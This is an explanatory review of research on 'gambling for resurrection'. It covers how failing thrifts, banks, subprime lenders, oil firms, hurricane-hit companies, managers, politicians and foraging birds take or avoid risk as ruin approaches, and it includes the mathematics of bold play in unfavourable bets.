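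A thrift could report income from a loan before the borrower had paid anything. If a developer wanted $1 million for two years, at 12 percent interest and with a 4 percent fee, the thrift would lend $1.28 million and pay itself the $240,000 of interest and the $40,000 fee out of the loan. It could book the fee as income immediately. The developer could not miss an interest payment for two years, since the thrift was making the payments, and by then the thrift could have covered any losses by making new loans. Such fees accounted for nearly all the net income of the fastest-growing thrifts in 1983 and 1984.

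A gambler or a looter could have made that loan. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the thrift stood to gain much if the project succeeded. Some thrifts took a share in the projects they financed, so a property boom could have made them solvent again. A thrift had little prospect of a large gain if it lent the full appraised value, had no claim on the developer's other assets and never checked whether anyone was building. Its owners might still have made a lot of money from the fees. But an incompetent manager could also have made such a loan. The FDIC thinks that most thrifts were not riddled with fraud and that few had managers who understood this kind of lending.

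Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan (1996), whose work Balla and colleagues summarise, found that insolvent and nearly insolvent thrifts paid dividends when they could have kept the earnings. This could be a sign of looting, since a thrift that hopes to recover needs its capital, but a thrift gambling on recovery might pay dividends too. Shareholders of a nearly insolvent thrift would gain little from money left inside it, for the same reason that they would not put in more. Payments worth more than the owners' whole stake would be much stronger evidence of looting, because no hope of recovery could justify them.

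Timing should also help distinguish looters from gamblers, since a looter need not wait until the thrift is in trouble. If rising property prices made the thrift solvent, a gambler should become more careful because he would have something to protect, while a looter would carry on looting. Industry totals cannot show these differences, so the evidence has to come from the histories of individual thrifts.

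### What the average distressed bank does

If banks usually take more risk when they are near failure, the pattern should appear in a large sample of weak banks. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) tests this on American data from 1985–94 and 2005–14. Both periods include a banking crisis, and capital rules were much looser at the start of the first period.

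A bank counted as distressed in a given quarter if it was in the bottom tenth of the sample on both equity as a share of assets and the Z-score. The Z-score measures how large a loss the bank's capital and usual earnings could absorb, relative to how much its earnings normally vary. About 4.1 percent of the quarterly observations in the first period met both tests, and 3.1 percent in the second. Distressed banks' chance of failing within three years was higher by about 18 percentage points in the first period and 19 in the second, when the average bank's chance was 2 percent or less.

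On average, these banks became more cautious. Outside a crisis, their ratio of equity to assets rose by about 0.8 percentage points over the following year, a large change for a bank. It rose by less during crises. The banks closed branches, cut staff, reduced their dividends and raised new equity. They also lowered the interest rates they offered depositors, whereas insolvent thrifts in Texas raised theirs.

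Their assets seem to have become safer too. The share of bad loans fell, earnings became steadier and Z-scores improved. In the second period, banks also reduced their risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier assets more weight. Loans to the banks' own executives declined, which is hard to reconcile with widespread looting.

The worst gamblers may have failed before the year was up and dropped out of the data, so Ben-David and colleagues repeated the analysis over a single quarter, when few banks would have had time to fail. The results were very similar. Banks that did fail were also cutting assets and staff in the quarters before failure, and they stopped paying dividends. Their equity still fell sharply relative to assets, because they were losing money and most did not raise new equity. Someone who looked only at their rising leverage could easily mistake those losses for a gamble.

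A few reckless banks can still go unnoticed in an average. If nine distressed banks in ten raised their equity by one percentage point of assets and the tenth let it fall by one point, the average would rise by 0.8 points. The tenth bank could cost the insurer more than all the others together, especially if it grew as fast as Empire. The researchers accept that some distressed banks may gamble. They also note that they observe only the net effect, so the temptation to gamble might have made banks less cautious than they would otherwise have been.

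Distressed banks may also have taken hidden risks, although the researchers think it improbable that these banks, on average, added such risks while reducing the ones that could be measured. Some of the measures would be misleading for a thrift like Empire, because a lender that grows quickly can report a low share of bad loans when most of its loans are too new to have gone bad. But fast growth cannot explain the average result, because the average distressed bank was shrinking.

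A more serious limitation is that most of the banks the study classed as distressed survived. A bank that will probably survive still has a charter to protect, and the theory predicts that it may be careful. By contrast, hundreds of thrifts in the 1980s had no tangible capital and could expect the regulator to leave them open anyway. The study is strong evidence against the idea that weak banks generally gamble, but weaker evidence about banks with nothing left to lose.

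Supervision may explain part of the caution. A 1991 law requires American regulators to act against a bank as its capital falls, before it runs out. If a bank shrinks because an examiner ordered it to, we learn little about what its owners wanted. Distressed banks did rebuild their capital faster after the law took effect. But they rebuilt it more slowly in 2005–14, when the law was still in force, and the stricter rules that followed the 2008 crisis made no visible difference. The researchers warn that because governments change the rules in response to crises, it is hard to separate a law's effects from those of the conditions that produced it.

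The researchers also expected that banks with publicly traded shares might take more risk than private banks, because investors who own many stocks can afford to lose one. They found little difference between the two. This fits poorly with a simple account in which shareholders' incentives decide how much risk a distressed bank takes.

### Interest-rate bets in 2022 and 2023

In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly, and the long-term bonds and loans that banks held lost much of their value. Silicon Valley Bank, a large lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023. This episode is useful because a bank that had lost money when rates rose could gamble simply by keeping its long-term bonds and not hedging them. If rates fell, it could win the money back.

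The usual hedge against this risk is an interest-rate swap, a contract in which the bank pays a fixed rate and receives one that rises with the market. In *Book Value Risk Management of Banks*, Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected data on these and other hedges from regulatory filings and company reports, and found that most banks hardly hedged at all. At the end of 2021, more than three-quarters of the banks that had to report their swaps used none to hedge this risk.

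Silicon Valley Bank had hedged about 12 percent of its securities at the end of 2021, but only 0.4 percent a year later. Removing the hedges raised the duration of its assets from 3.7 to 5.6 years. Duration is roughly the percentage of its value that an asset loses when interest rates rise by one percentage point, so the bank had made its assets about 50 percent more sensitive to further increases.

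Other banks cut their hedges too. Among the quarter of hedging banks with the largest reductions, hedges fell by about 30 percentage points as a share of securities. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because these banks were selected for their large reductions. The cuts were larger at banks with less capital, more uninsured deposits and more long-term securities, which is more informative because these banks had the most reason to hedge. This pattern is the reverse of Varraso's model, in which weak banks avoid interest-rate risk.

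Granja and colleagues "speculate" that some of these banks were gambling for resurrection. The researchers add that accounting rules helped weak banks avoid attention. A bank that intends and is able to hold a bond until it matures can record it at roughly what it paid and ignore later changes in the market price. Banks moved nearly $1 trillion of securities into this category in 2021 and 2022, which kept about $175 billion of losses off their balance sheets. Weaker banks were more likely to do this. Like the thrifts' goodwill, the change did not reduce the losses but could give the banks more time.

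*Underwater* (Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery, 2025) finds that large American banks tried to reduce some risks. It uses data on individual bonds held by 30 to 35 banks, each with at least $100 billion in assets. These banks cut their quarterly bond purchases from about 20 percent of their portfolios at the peak in 2021 to 3 or 4 percent in most of 2022–23, and the bonds they did buy had a duration about one year shorter. A bank that wanted to bet on falling interest rates would have bought longer bonds.

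Much of the extra risk arose without anyone choosing it. More than half of the banks' securities were bonds backed by mortgages, which American homeowners can usually repay early. When interest rates rise, homeowners keep their low-rate mortgages, so the bonds last longer and become more sensitive to rates. The duration of bonds that can be repaid early rose from about 4 years to 6. Banks that held more of them in 2019 saw larger increases in risk, and these holdings were unrelated to the usual measures of incentive to shift risk.

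Banks apparently kept bonds that had lost value to protect their reported capital, rather than because they expected those bonds to do best. A bank that sells a bond for less than its recorded value has to report the loss. In 2022–23, compared with bonds priced below their recorded value, the odds of a sale were about three times as high for bonds priced close to it and more than eight times as high for bonds priced above it. The reluctance to sell at a loss remained when researchers compared banks that held the same bond in the same quarter but had recorded it at different values. It was more than twice as strong at banks whose regulatory capital would fall only if they sold.

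Accounting rules also made hedging harder. Without special accounting treatment, a bank must report losses on a hedge even when gains on the bond cancel them out. To qualify for that treatment, the bank must document that each hedge works, which is costly and especially difficult for mortgage bonds. Bonds that a bank has promised to hold to maturity do not qualify. Banks had hedged 61 percent of the interest-rate risk on eligible Treasuries but only 11 percent on eligible mortgage bonds.

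The two groups disagree about how much this matters. Granja and colleagues found no relationship between a bank's use of swaps and the share of its securities it planned to hold to maturity, and they call hedge accounting "a convenient scapegoat". They note that most banks had plenty of eligible securities left to hedge. Fuster and colleagues reply that this claim is based on the bonds' value rather than their risk, and treats mortgage bonds as if they were as easy to hedge as Treasuries. By their measure, nearly a third of the large banks that hedged in 2022–23 had already covered at least 80 percent of the risk on their eligible Treasuries.

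For large banks in general, the accounting explanation seems better because it accounts for both what they did and what they avoided, while a desire for more risk does not explain why they bought shorter-term securities. But when selling at a loss could make a bank fail, refusing to sell can be both a way to protect its reported capital and a gamble for resurrection. Robert Litan, Martin Lowy and Lawrence White, whom Fuster and colleagues quote, wrote in *Fortune* that Silicon Valley Bank had lost about $7 billion on its bonds by the end of March 2022, against equity of $16 billion. They wrote that it "chose to roll the dice" instead of selling, which would have meant admitting the loss and perhaps failing at once.

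The obstacles to hedging explain why a bank might not add a hedge better than they explain why it would remove one. Silicon Valley Bank removed hedges it already had, and that decision is the best candidate for a gamble in this episode. But we lack evidence that its managers expected the bank to fail if they kept the hedges. They could have made the same trade because they thought interest rates would soon fall, or because they worried about the bank's income if rates fell.

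## How distressed companies and their managers behave near ruin

Most companies borrow from banks and bondholders, who, unlike insured depositors, lose money if the company fails. These lenders can charge more, attach covenants or refuse to renew a loan. Limited liability still gives the owners of a nearly insolvent company a reason to gamble, but gambling should be harder for them than it was for the owners of an insolvent thrift.

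Eisdorfer (2008) looked for gambling in how companies respond to uncertainty. When the future becomes harder to predict, a healthy company has a reason to wait before it builds a new plant, since it may soon know more. The owners of a distressed company have a reason to go ahead, because uncertainty makes a large win more likely and lenders would bear much of a loss. Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2018), in *In the Path of the Storm*, report that Eisdorfer found healthy firms invested less and distressed firms invested more when volatility rose across the market. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how much the firms invested, not how risky their projects were. The same three researchers had earlier traced the pattern to distressed firms that nobody had yet identified as distressed, such as those still complying with their covenants.

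### New Century's interest-only loans

New Century Financial was the second-largest subprime mortgage lender in the United States, lending mainly to people who did not meet ordinary lenders' standards. It went bankrupt in 2007. In *Going for broke*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2010) use the company's loan records to argue that it began gambling for resurrection in 2004.

New Century sold most of its loans to investors but kept more and more of them. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in mid-2004, which made New Century's borrowing more expensive while many of its loans still paid fixed rates. Landier and colleagues roughly estimate that by mid-2006 this effect alone would have cut the market value of its equity from $1.3 billion to $1 billion. Borrowers with adjustable-rate loans faced higher payments and began to default more often.

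In 2004 New Century suddenly started making interest-only loans, on which borrowers repaid none of the principal for at least the first two years. The monthly payment then jumped by about three times as much as on an ordinary adjustable-rate loan. Many borrowers could cope only by refinancing, which was much easier if the house had gained value. Interest-only loans and "balloon" loans, which left a large sum to pay at the end, together grew from nothing to about 35 percent of the company's lending.

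Shareholders of a troubled lender can prefer a loan that earns less on average, because they collect only if the lender survives. Suppose house prices are equally likely to rise or fall, and the lender will fail if they fall. An ordinary loan earns 10 either way. An interest-only loan earns 15 if prices rise and nothing if they fall, an average of 7.5. Since the shareholders collect only if prices rise, the interest-only loan is worth 7.5 to them and the ordinary loan only 5.

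New Century's lending fits this reasoning. Across 89 metropolitan areas, it made a larger share of interest-only loans where house prices had historically moved with prices in the places where it had already lent. A company that cared only about survival would probably have looked for something that paid off when house prices fell, since that was when it would need the money, unless it was already so weak that only a spectacular boom could save it. So if New Century was gambling, it was more likely because its creditors would bear the losses. Looting seems less likely, because the three founders still held shares worth $147 million in 2005 and had sold fewer shares than the company had granted them.

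One problem with calling this a gamble for resurrection is that other subprime lenders made the same change, as Landier and colleagues acknowledge. The rate rises may have pushed the whole industry into gambling, but lenders may simply have believed that house prices would keep rising, and buyers in expensive cities needed low initial payments. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether healthier lenders moved into these loans more slowly.

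The other problem is that New Century did not look like a company expecting ruin. Its book equity rose from $0.5 billion to $1.9 billion during 2004, and it sold new shares several times between 2001 and 2005. Landier and colleagues use an example that assumes a 3 percent chance of default to show that even a modest risk of failure can distort a company's choices. This is a good argument for risk shifting, but it doesn't require anyone to feel desperate.

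### Oil companies near default

An oil company in trouble has an unusually quick way to gamble. It can drill an exploratory well in search of a new reservoir, which takes from one month to a few months, and a big discovery could rescue it. The safer choice is a development well in a reservoir known to be productive. Gilje collected figures on both kinds of drilling from the annual reports of 184 American oil and gas companies between 1997 and 2010. About 26 percent of the exploratory wells failed, compared with 4 percent of the development wells. But in 13 percent of the yearly observations, a company's exploration found reserves worth at least ten times what the company had spent on it.

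The companies put an average of 32 percent of their investment into exploration, and a smaller share when they had more debt. In the year before a bankruptcy, the share was lower by about 24 percent of the average company's share, although only 16 companies in the sample went bankrupt.

However, companies choose how much to borrow, and one that plans to play safe may borrow more for that reason. Gilje therefore used the collapses in energy prices of 1998 and 2008. In January 2008, oil for December delivery traded at $94 a barrel, but by December the price was $41. Companies that had similar debts relative to their assets before the collapse were hit differently, because some owned more oil and others more gas. The estimated chance of default rose from 3 percent to 44 percent among the hardest hit, and from 4 percent to 18 percent in the comparison group.

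The hardest-hit companies then cut their exploration share, relative to the comparison group, by about three-quarters of the average company's share. Total investment was similar in the two groups afterwards, so the hardest-hit companies had moved their money to safer wells rather than stopped drilling. Gilje found no such difference when he repeated the comparison around 2001 and 2005, when prices had not collapsed.

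This is strong evidence against a general rule that companies gamble as they approach ruin. Companies could explore legally and quickly, and Gilje found no loan contracts that restricted exploration. The cuts were concentrated among companies with short-term debt, more bank debt and stricter financial covenants, which suggests that lenders helped cause them. But companies did not take on these kinds of debt at random, so something else about them may explain part of the difference.

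### Companies hit by hurricanes

A hurricane can push a company towards bankruptcy without anyone having chosen it. Hurricanes are hard to predict, and only about half of the American companies with substantial exposure insure against them. Aretz and colleagues compared 178 companies based in hurricane-damaged counties with thousands of observations of companies elsewhere. The affected companies' average chance of defaulting within a year rose from 7.5 percent in the month before a hurricane to 14.3 percent nine months after it. For the comparison companies, it rose from 6.3 to 8.3 percent.

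The researchers treated each company as a portfolio of businesses and scored its risk as the yearly volatility of the whole portfolio, taking account of how much the businesses rise and fall together. They measured each business's riskiness using the share prices of companies that operated only in its industry. They held each industry's riskiness fixed, so a company's score changed only when it shifted money between businesses. When Halliburton reorganised itself around oil and gas services in 2007, for example, its score rose from 27.1 to 36.3 percent.

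A hurricane might change a company's plans for reasons unrelated to bankruptcy, such as damage to its customers. To allow for this, Aretz and colleagues compared distressed companies with healthy ones that hurricanes had also hit, then subtracted the difference between distressed and healthy companies that no hurricane had hit. They called a company "moderately distressed" if its default risk before the strike was between the 60th and 90th percentiles, and "highly distressed" if it was in the top tenth.

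| | Moderately distressed | Highly distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of default within a year | 5.9% | 53.4% |
| Effect of a hurricane on the risk score | +0.86 points | −1.13 points |
| Failed in years 3–10, hit by a hurricane | 35% | 29% |
| Failed in years 3–10, not hit | 23% | 33% |
| Had recently broken a covenant | 18% | 52% |

The moderately distressed companies took more risk. The increase of 0.86 points is large for scores that rarely move much. The simple before-and-after rise, 1.2 points, was larger than at least 90 percent of the changes in the whole sample. The companies tended to close their safer businesses, and they did not put the proceeds into cash. They also moved new investment towards industries with poorer growth prospects, as judged by the stock market's valuation of those industries' assets. Together with the higher failure rate, this suggests they were accepting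 worse bets at their lenders' expense. Eisdorfer had likewise found that distressed firms' investments created less value when uncertainty was high.

The highly distressed companies did not take more risk, and may have taken less. They too changed direction after a hurricane, becoming almost 30 percentage points more likely to switch their main line of business, but they moved to safer industries with better prospects.

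The fall in risk among highly distressed companies is much less certain than the rise among moderately distressed ones. Aretz and colleagues tested both by randomly reassigning the hurricanes among the companies 10,000 times. Only 3.3 percent of the reassignments produced an effect as extreme as the observed rise, but 26.7 percent produced one as extreme as the observed fall, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

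The study could also have missed some gambling. It includes only companies with complete records for two years before and two years after the hurricane, so a company that bet everything and failed within a year would not appear. Highly distressed companies were the most likely to fail that fast. The risk score does not measure differences within an industry, so a struggling drug company that staked its future on one unlikely drug would look no riskier than before.

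Even so, the results fit badly with the idea that people gamble because they expect ruin. A company with a 6 percent chance of default does not expect ruin, although it has more reason to worry after a hurricane. It can still profit from shifting risk to its lenders, as New Century could. The companies with good reason to expect ruin, whose average chance of defaulting within a year was over 50 percent, did not raise their risk. Gilje's hardest-hit companies, at 44 percent, were much closer to this group than to the moderately distressed one, so the two studies may not conflict.

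### Why the response might reverse

Aretz and colleagues favour the explanation that lenders take control once a company has broken a covenant. About half of the highly distressed companies had broken one in the two years before the hurricane. Among moderately distressed companies, those that had kept their covenants raised their risk score by 1.02 points after a hurricane, while those that had broken one lowered it by 2.16. The second estimate probably rests on very few companies, and companies that break covenants may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not observe. But the two groups were at a broadly similar level of distress and moved in opposite directions, as we would expect if lenders were responsible.

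If this explanation is right, owners may still want to gamble as ruin approaches, perhaps more than ever, but no longer be in charge. Gambling should then be most common among companies that are weak enough to gain from it but not yet weak enough for lenders to step in. It should continue all the way to insolvency only where nobody steps in, as when regulators left insolvent thrifts open in the 1980s and let them grow. Expecting ruin therefore leads to a gamble only when whoever would gain from it is still able to take the risk.

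Some evidence suggests that managers become cautious even when lenders don't specifically restrict their risk-taking. Gilje cites a study by Joshua Rauh (2009), who found that companies' pension funds took less risk as the companies' finances deteriorated. As with exploration, the loan contracts did not limit these investments. The managers may have been protecting their careers or their ability to borrow again.

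Other evidence suggests that managers do act for shareholders unless something stops them. Bo Becker and Per Strömberg (2012), whose work Aretz and colleagues summarise, studied a change in American law that made managers consider creditors' interests when a company was in serious trouble. Shares and earnings became less volatile afterwards at distressed companies, but also at healthy ones, which the new duty should hardly have affected.

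A simpler possibility is that companies close to ruin can't afford to gamble. The highly distressed companies in the hurricane study ran down their cash after the storm. A bank can raise money for a bet by taking more insured deposits, but a manufacturer without cash or willing lenders may have to sell assets instead. If so, we should expect distressed companies to make only gambles that cost little up front, such as keeping a risky business they could have sold.

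### Managers facing a ruinous loss

Company accounts show what a firm did but not what its managers would have preferred. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, asked managers directly. They recruited 237 managers from 53 firms in the United States, Canada and Europe, and 224 gave usable answers. A computer offered each manager a series of imaginary choices, typically between a certain loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. Both options lose $10 on average.

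The researchers summarised each manager's answers in one number, α, which describes how much worse a large shortfall is than a small one. They took the target to be zero and defined the risk of an option as

risk = average of (shortfall below the target)^α

The certain loss has a risk of 10^α and the gamble has a risk of ½ × 20^α, which is smaller whenever α is below 1. A manager who prefers the gamble therefore has an α below 1 and counts a $20 loss as less than twice as bad as a $10 loss. The program could estimate α exactly by changing the odds until the manager found the two options equally good.

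When no loss could ruin anyone, 71 percent of the managers preferred risk. The share ranged from 55 to 83 percent across five groups. It was lowest in the group with the largest stakes, whose members imagined risking millions of dollars of their company's money. About half of the managers in that group were vice presidents or above.

The researchers then asked the same managers to choose between a certain loss of $10 million and an even chance of losing either $20 million or nothing. They told the managers that a $20 million loss would leave the company severely short of cash and might bankrupt it. According to the paper's abstract, 64 percent of the 75 managers "switched to risk averse behavior". Only 55 percent had preferred risk before, so 64 percent could not have switched. The figure is probably the total share who avoided risk when ruin was possible, compared with 45 percent when it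 was not.

The managers in this experiment could keep the company safe by accepting a certain $10 million loss, and only the gamble put it in danger. Someone who gambles for resurrection faces the reverse situation, in which caution leads to ruin and the gamble offers a way out. A manager who cared only about the company's survival would accept the certain loss here, but would gamble if a $10 million loss were also fatal. The experiment shows that many managers will give up a chance of avoiding a loss in order to avoid ruin. People sometimes cite it as evidence that managers become cautious near ruin, but it did not test what they would do if they thought the company was already doomed.

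The choices were also hypothetical, and the managers knew the odds exactly. March and Shapira concluded in 1987 that real managers pay little attention to estimates of probability and are strongly affected by which performance target they focus on. They also found that managers distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling, so a manager might make a desperate bet while sincerely denying that it was a gamble, as Popejoy might have done at American Savings.

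### Targets, survival and rigidity

March and Shapira proposed that whether poor results make managers bold or cautious depends on where the managers focus their attention. Managers who focus on a target the company has missed see a gap that a successful risk could close, while those who focus on the point at which the company would fail see each further loss as bringing failure closer, and try to avoid it. Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, tested the theory in four randomised studies. In one of them, people who focused on a target chose the risky option more often when they were below it than when they were above it.

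Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed a different reason for caution, known as threat rigidity. On this view, a serious threat makes people anxious, and anxious people take in less information and consider fewer options. They may fail to gamble because they never think of a suitable gamble. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found only six earlier studies showing that poor performance affected how much risk companies took. Four found that it led to more risk-taking, and two found that it led to less. The researchers who found less had predicted the opposite, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain their results.

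Audia and Greve thought company size might explain the disagreement. Suppose a small company and a large one both aim for a profit of 10 and make only 3. The small company might fail if its profit fell to 0, while the large one has plenty of assets and could survive a loss of 20. The small company is closer to failure than to its target, so its managers should worry about failure and play safe. The large company is closer to its target, so its managers should take risks to reach it.

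A study of 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995 treated expanding a shipyard as a risky decision because demand for ships fluctuates so much. Among companies that had missed their targets, worse results made small companies expand less. Worse results made large companies expand more or had no effect, depending on the measure of expansion.

The result fits the theory, but it has other possible explanations. A small shipbuilder with poor results might want to expand but be unable to borrow the money, and its owners might be unwilling to put in more of their own, for the reason Myers gave. A shipyard is also a slow investment. Gilje makes a similar point about research spending, which rarely pays off soon enough to save a company about to go bankrupt. Managers desperate for a rescue would probably look for something faster, like an exploratory well.

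The theory of shifting attention, as Audia and Greve apply it, also covers only companies still above the point of failure. It predicts that managers will become more careful as their company nears that point, but not what they will do once they believe the company will fail even if they are careful.

Threat rigidity could apply even then, because people who believe they are doomed may be the most anxious of all. But a rigid company keeps doing what it was doing before, which may itself be risky. A shipbuilder too frightened to expand avoids a risk, but a bank too frightened to sell its long-term bonds is still betting that interest rates will fall.

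## Survival thresholds and the value of variance

Limited liability gives owners a reason to gamble with their creditors' money. People who bear the whole loss themselves can also have good reason to gamble, if all that matters is whether they end up above a survival threshold. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed this problem for a gambler in a casino. In Shepp's (2009) version, the casino's bets are slightly unfair, and the mafia will kill the player if she does not repay the money she owes them.

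Suppose a gambler has $20 and will be killed unless she pays $40 in the morning. She can bet on red at an American roulette table, which doubles her stake with probability 18/38, or about 47 percent. She has to bet, so her only decision is how much to stake on each spin.

### One large bet or many small ones

If she stakes the whole $20 at once, she survives with probability 47 percent. If she bets $1 at a time until she has either $40 or nothing, her chance is only about 11 percent. For bets of a fixed size, let *p* be the probability of winning each one and *q* the probability of losing it. If she has enough money for *i* bets and needs enough for *N*, then

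chance of reaching the target = (1 − (*q*/*p*)^*i*) ÷ (1 − (*q*/*p*)^*N*)

With $1 bets, *i* is 20, *N* is 40 and *q*/*p* is 20/18. The table gives the results for other stakes and for a casino where the odds are reversed in her favour.

| Stake | Chance of survival at 18/38 | Chance of survival at 20/38 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 47% | 53% |
| $10 | 45% | 55% |
| $5 | 40% | 60% |
| $2 | 26% | 74% |
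| $1 | 11% | 89% |

With a fair coin the chance is *i*/*N*, which is 50 percent for every stake in the table. The size of the bet matters only because the odds move her money in one direction on average, which mathematicians call drift. At 18/38 she loses about 5 cents on each $1 bet, on average. After 100 such bets she would be down about $5 on average, with a typical spread of $10 around that figure. After 400 she would be down $21, but the spread would only have doubled to $20. The longer she plays, the more the drift outweighs her luck. A single $20 bet has the same $20 spread but an average loss of only about $1.

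So variance helps her when the drift is towards ruin and hurts her when the drift is away from it. *A random journey through the math of gambling* (Bartesaghi, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a player has a 45 percent chance of winning each $1 bet. The player fails 65 percent of the time when trying to win $3 before losing $3, and nearly 90 percent of the time when trying to win $10 before losing $10.

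*Two-person red-and-black games with bet-dependent win probability functions* recounts Dubins and Savage's proof that no strategy beats "bold play" when the odds are unfair. A bold player stakes everything she has or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less. If our player had $30, she would stake only the $10 she needed. If she lost, she could still stake the remaining $20, so her overall chance of reaching the target would be 72 percent, compared with 34 percent for $1 bets.

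When the odds are favourable, she should make the smallest bets she can. *Timid Play is Optimal When the Trials are Favorable* adds that if the casino allows bets of any size, she can get as close to certain success as she likes by betting small enough. With a 20/38 chance of winning each bet, she would miss her goal less than once in a billion attempts if she bet ten cents at a time. But small bets take time. Even $1 stakes would require about 300 bets on average, and if the casino were about to close, she might have to bet boldly despite the good odds.

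### What the player has to believe

The case for the $20 bet depends on her knowing where the threshold is. If she owes only $20, betting turns certain survival into a 47 percent chance of survival. If she knows only that the debt is between nothing and $40, with every amount equally likely, she has a 50 percent chance of being able to pay if she keeps her $20. Betting it gives her a 47 percent chance, because she could pay any possible debt if she won and none if she lost. She should therefore keep the money. She no longer has a reason to accept an unfair bet, although she is as poor as before and may well die.

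She also has to be right about the drift. If she bets boldly when the odds are in her favour, she survives 53 percent of the time instead of 89. If she bets timidly when they are against her, she survives 11 percent of the time instead of 47. Either mistake lowers her chance of survival by about 36.5 percentage points, so neither strategy is a safe default. She should bet boldly if she thinks the odds are more likely to be against her than for her.

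Finally, she has to consider what she would lose by waiting. Suppose a casino with favourable odds might open tomorrow, before the debt is due. If tonight's table will still be there, she should wait, since at worst she can make the same bet a day later. If the table closes for good tonight, she should wait only if the better casino is more than 53 percent likely to open. That casino would give her an 89 percent chance of success, and 53 percent of 89 percent is about the chance she has now. A player who bets immediately must think that her present chance will disappear, that her position will get worse or that nothing better is coming. A growing debt would be one reason to hurry. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* (Chen et al.) reports a proof that bold play remains the best strategy for unfair even-money bets when the target keeps rising.

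### German politicians and a risky leader

Elections also create a threshold, because a defeated politician is out of office whether the margin was one vote or thousands. In *Gambling for Re-election*, Langtry, Potrafke and colleagues (2024) tested whether members of the German parliament favoured a riskier party leader when their own seats were in danger. Leaders in wartime can face a similar threshold.

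In the model, members know roughly how popular each possible leader is but not how voters will see that leader by election day. Suppose a member expects to lose by 4 points. A safe leader might move the result by up to 5 points in either direction and a risky one by up to 10, with every value equally likely. The member has a 10 percent chance of winning under the safe leader and 30 percent under the risky one. Even if the risky leader lowers the party's result by 2 points on average, the member's chance is still 20 percent. A colleague who expects to win by 4 points would have a 90 percent chance under the safe leader and 70 percent under an equally popular risky one, and so would prefer the safe leader.

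In April 2021 the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, had to choose a joint candidate to succeed Angela Merkel as chancellor. The CDU's board backed its own chairman, Armin Laschet, against the CSU's Markus Söder. Seventy of the 200 CDU members of parliament then signed an internal letter opposing their board, which observers took as support for Söder. Someone leaked the letter to the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which reported that it existed but never published the signatories' names. The newspaper later gave the names to the researchers.

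Langtry and colleagues compared the signatures of 195 members with forecasts, made three days before the letter, of their chances of holding their constituencies. For each 10-point fall in a member's chance of re-election, the probability of having signed rose by 2.9 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise. In the full analysis, which adjusts for members' ideology, constituencies and other differences, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about 6 points. The relationship is clearer when the researchers use members' winning margins in 2017, long before anyone expected this contest, instead of the forecasts. The effect was much larger when they predicted members' chances from the party's local vote in 1990. That method assumes that historical party strength affected signing only through members' chances, but members from old party strongholds may also have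 been more loyal to the board.

The researchers report that only members who were standing again behaved this way, as the theory predicts, but the data don't establish that these members differed from those who were not standing. The estimate for the 42 who were not standing is about 2.2 points, nearly as large as for those who were, and is indistinguishable from zero mainly because the group is so small.

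Leaked names are valuable because politicians may vote differently when the public is watching. But signing a letter is somewhat different from casting a secret ballot, because the members who signed were openly defying their party's board. The researchers also had to count everyone who did not sign as a supporter of Laschet, including any who preferred to keep quiet.

A bigger problem is that Söder was more popular than Laschet. Langtry and colleagues called him riskier because two earlier CSU candidates had lost after polling well, choosing him would have thrown the CDU into turmoil, and he often changed his positions. They argue that if members had simply wanted the more electable leader, their choices would not have depended on their own chances of winning. But a member with a 95 percent chance of winning can gain at most 5 percentage points from a popular leader, while one in a close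 race can gain far more and so has a better reason to defy the board. That would produce the same pattern even if Söder were no riskier than Laschet. The researchers also found that voters' local opinions of Söder did not explain the signatures, but the same local popularity would still help a member in a close race more.

Most of these members were also not facing ruin. The average signatory was more likely than not to win, and some who lost their constituencies could return through party lists. In the simplest version of the model, where the two leadership candidates are equally popular, members prefer the riskier one only if their own chance of winning is below 50 percent. The study is better evidence that politicians in closer races wanted a new leader than that they wanted a riskier one.

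### Animals that might starve overnight

A small bird in winter is closer to the casino player's position, because it must store enough energy by dusk to survive the night and bears the whole loss if it fails. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* summarises a 1980 experiment in which Thomas Caraco and colleagues let yellow-eyed juncos choose between two feeders. One always held the same number of seeds, while the other held a varying number with the same average. Birds that were getting enough energy preferred the steady feeder, and birds that were running short preferred the variable one.

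David Stephens turned this into the energy-budget rule in 1981. If a bird's reserves plus its expected gains fall short of what it needs for the night, it should choose the more variable food source, and otherwise the steadier one. The standard model assumes that reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If the bird needs *R* and expects μ, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of σ, then

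chance of survival = 1 − Φ((*R* − μ) ÷ σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The table shows what this means for a bird that needs 100 units.

| Expected reserves | Survival with a standard deviation of 5 | Survival with a standard deviation of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | nearly 100% | 93% |
| 105 | 84% | 60% |
| 95 | 16% | 40% |
| 70 | nearly 0% | 7% |

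The bird would even accept lower average reserves to get more variance. It survives 23 percent of the time with expected reserves of 85 and a standard deviation of 20, but only 16 percent of the time with expected reserves of 95 and a standard deviation of 5.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find the switch. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found it. Rats, monkeys and people often repeat a risky choice after a win and abandon it after a loss. This also fits the rule badly, because an animal that has just lost a gamble is even further from its target and, under the rule, should never go back to the steady option.

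Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, defend a gradual version of the rule. In the table, variance adds 24 points to the bird's chance at 95 but only 7 at 70. Far above or below the threshold, the choice has little effect on survival, so natural selection would put little pressure on animals to choose well. Lim and colleagues add that the negative results tend to come from larger species, which can survive a night without meeting their daily needs. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the rule harder to test, because researchers who don't know how close an animal was to starving can explain away almost any failure to gamble.

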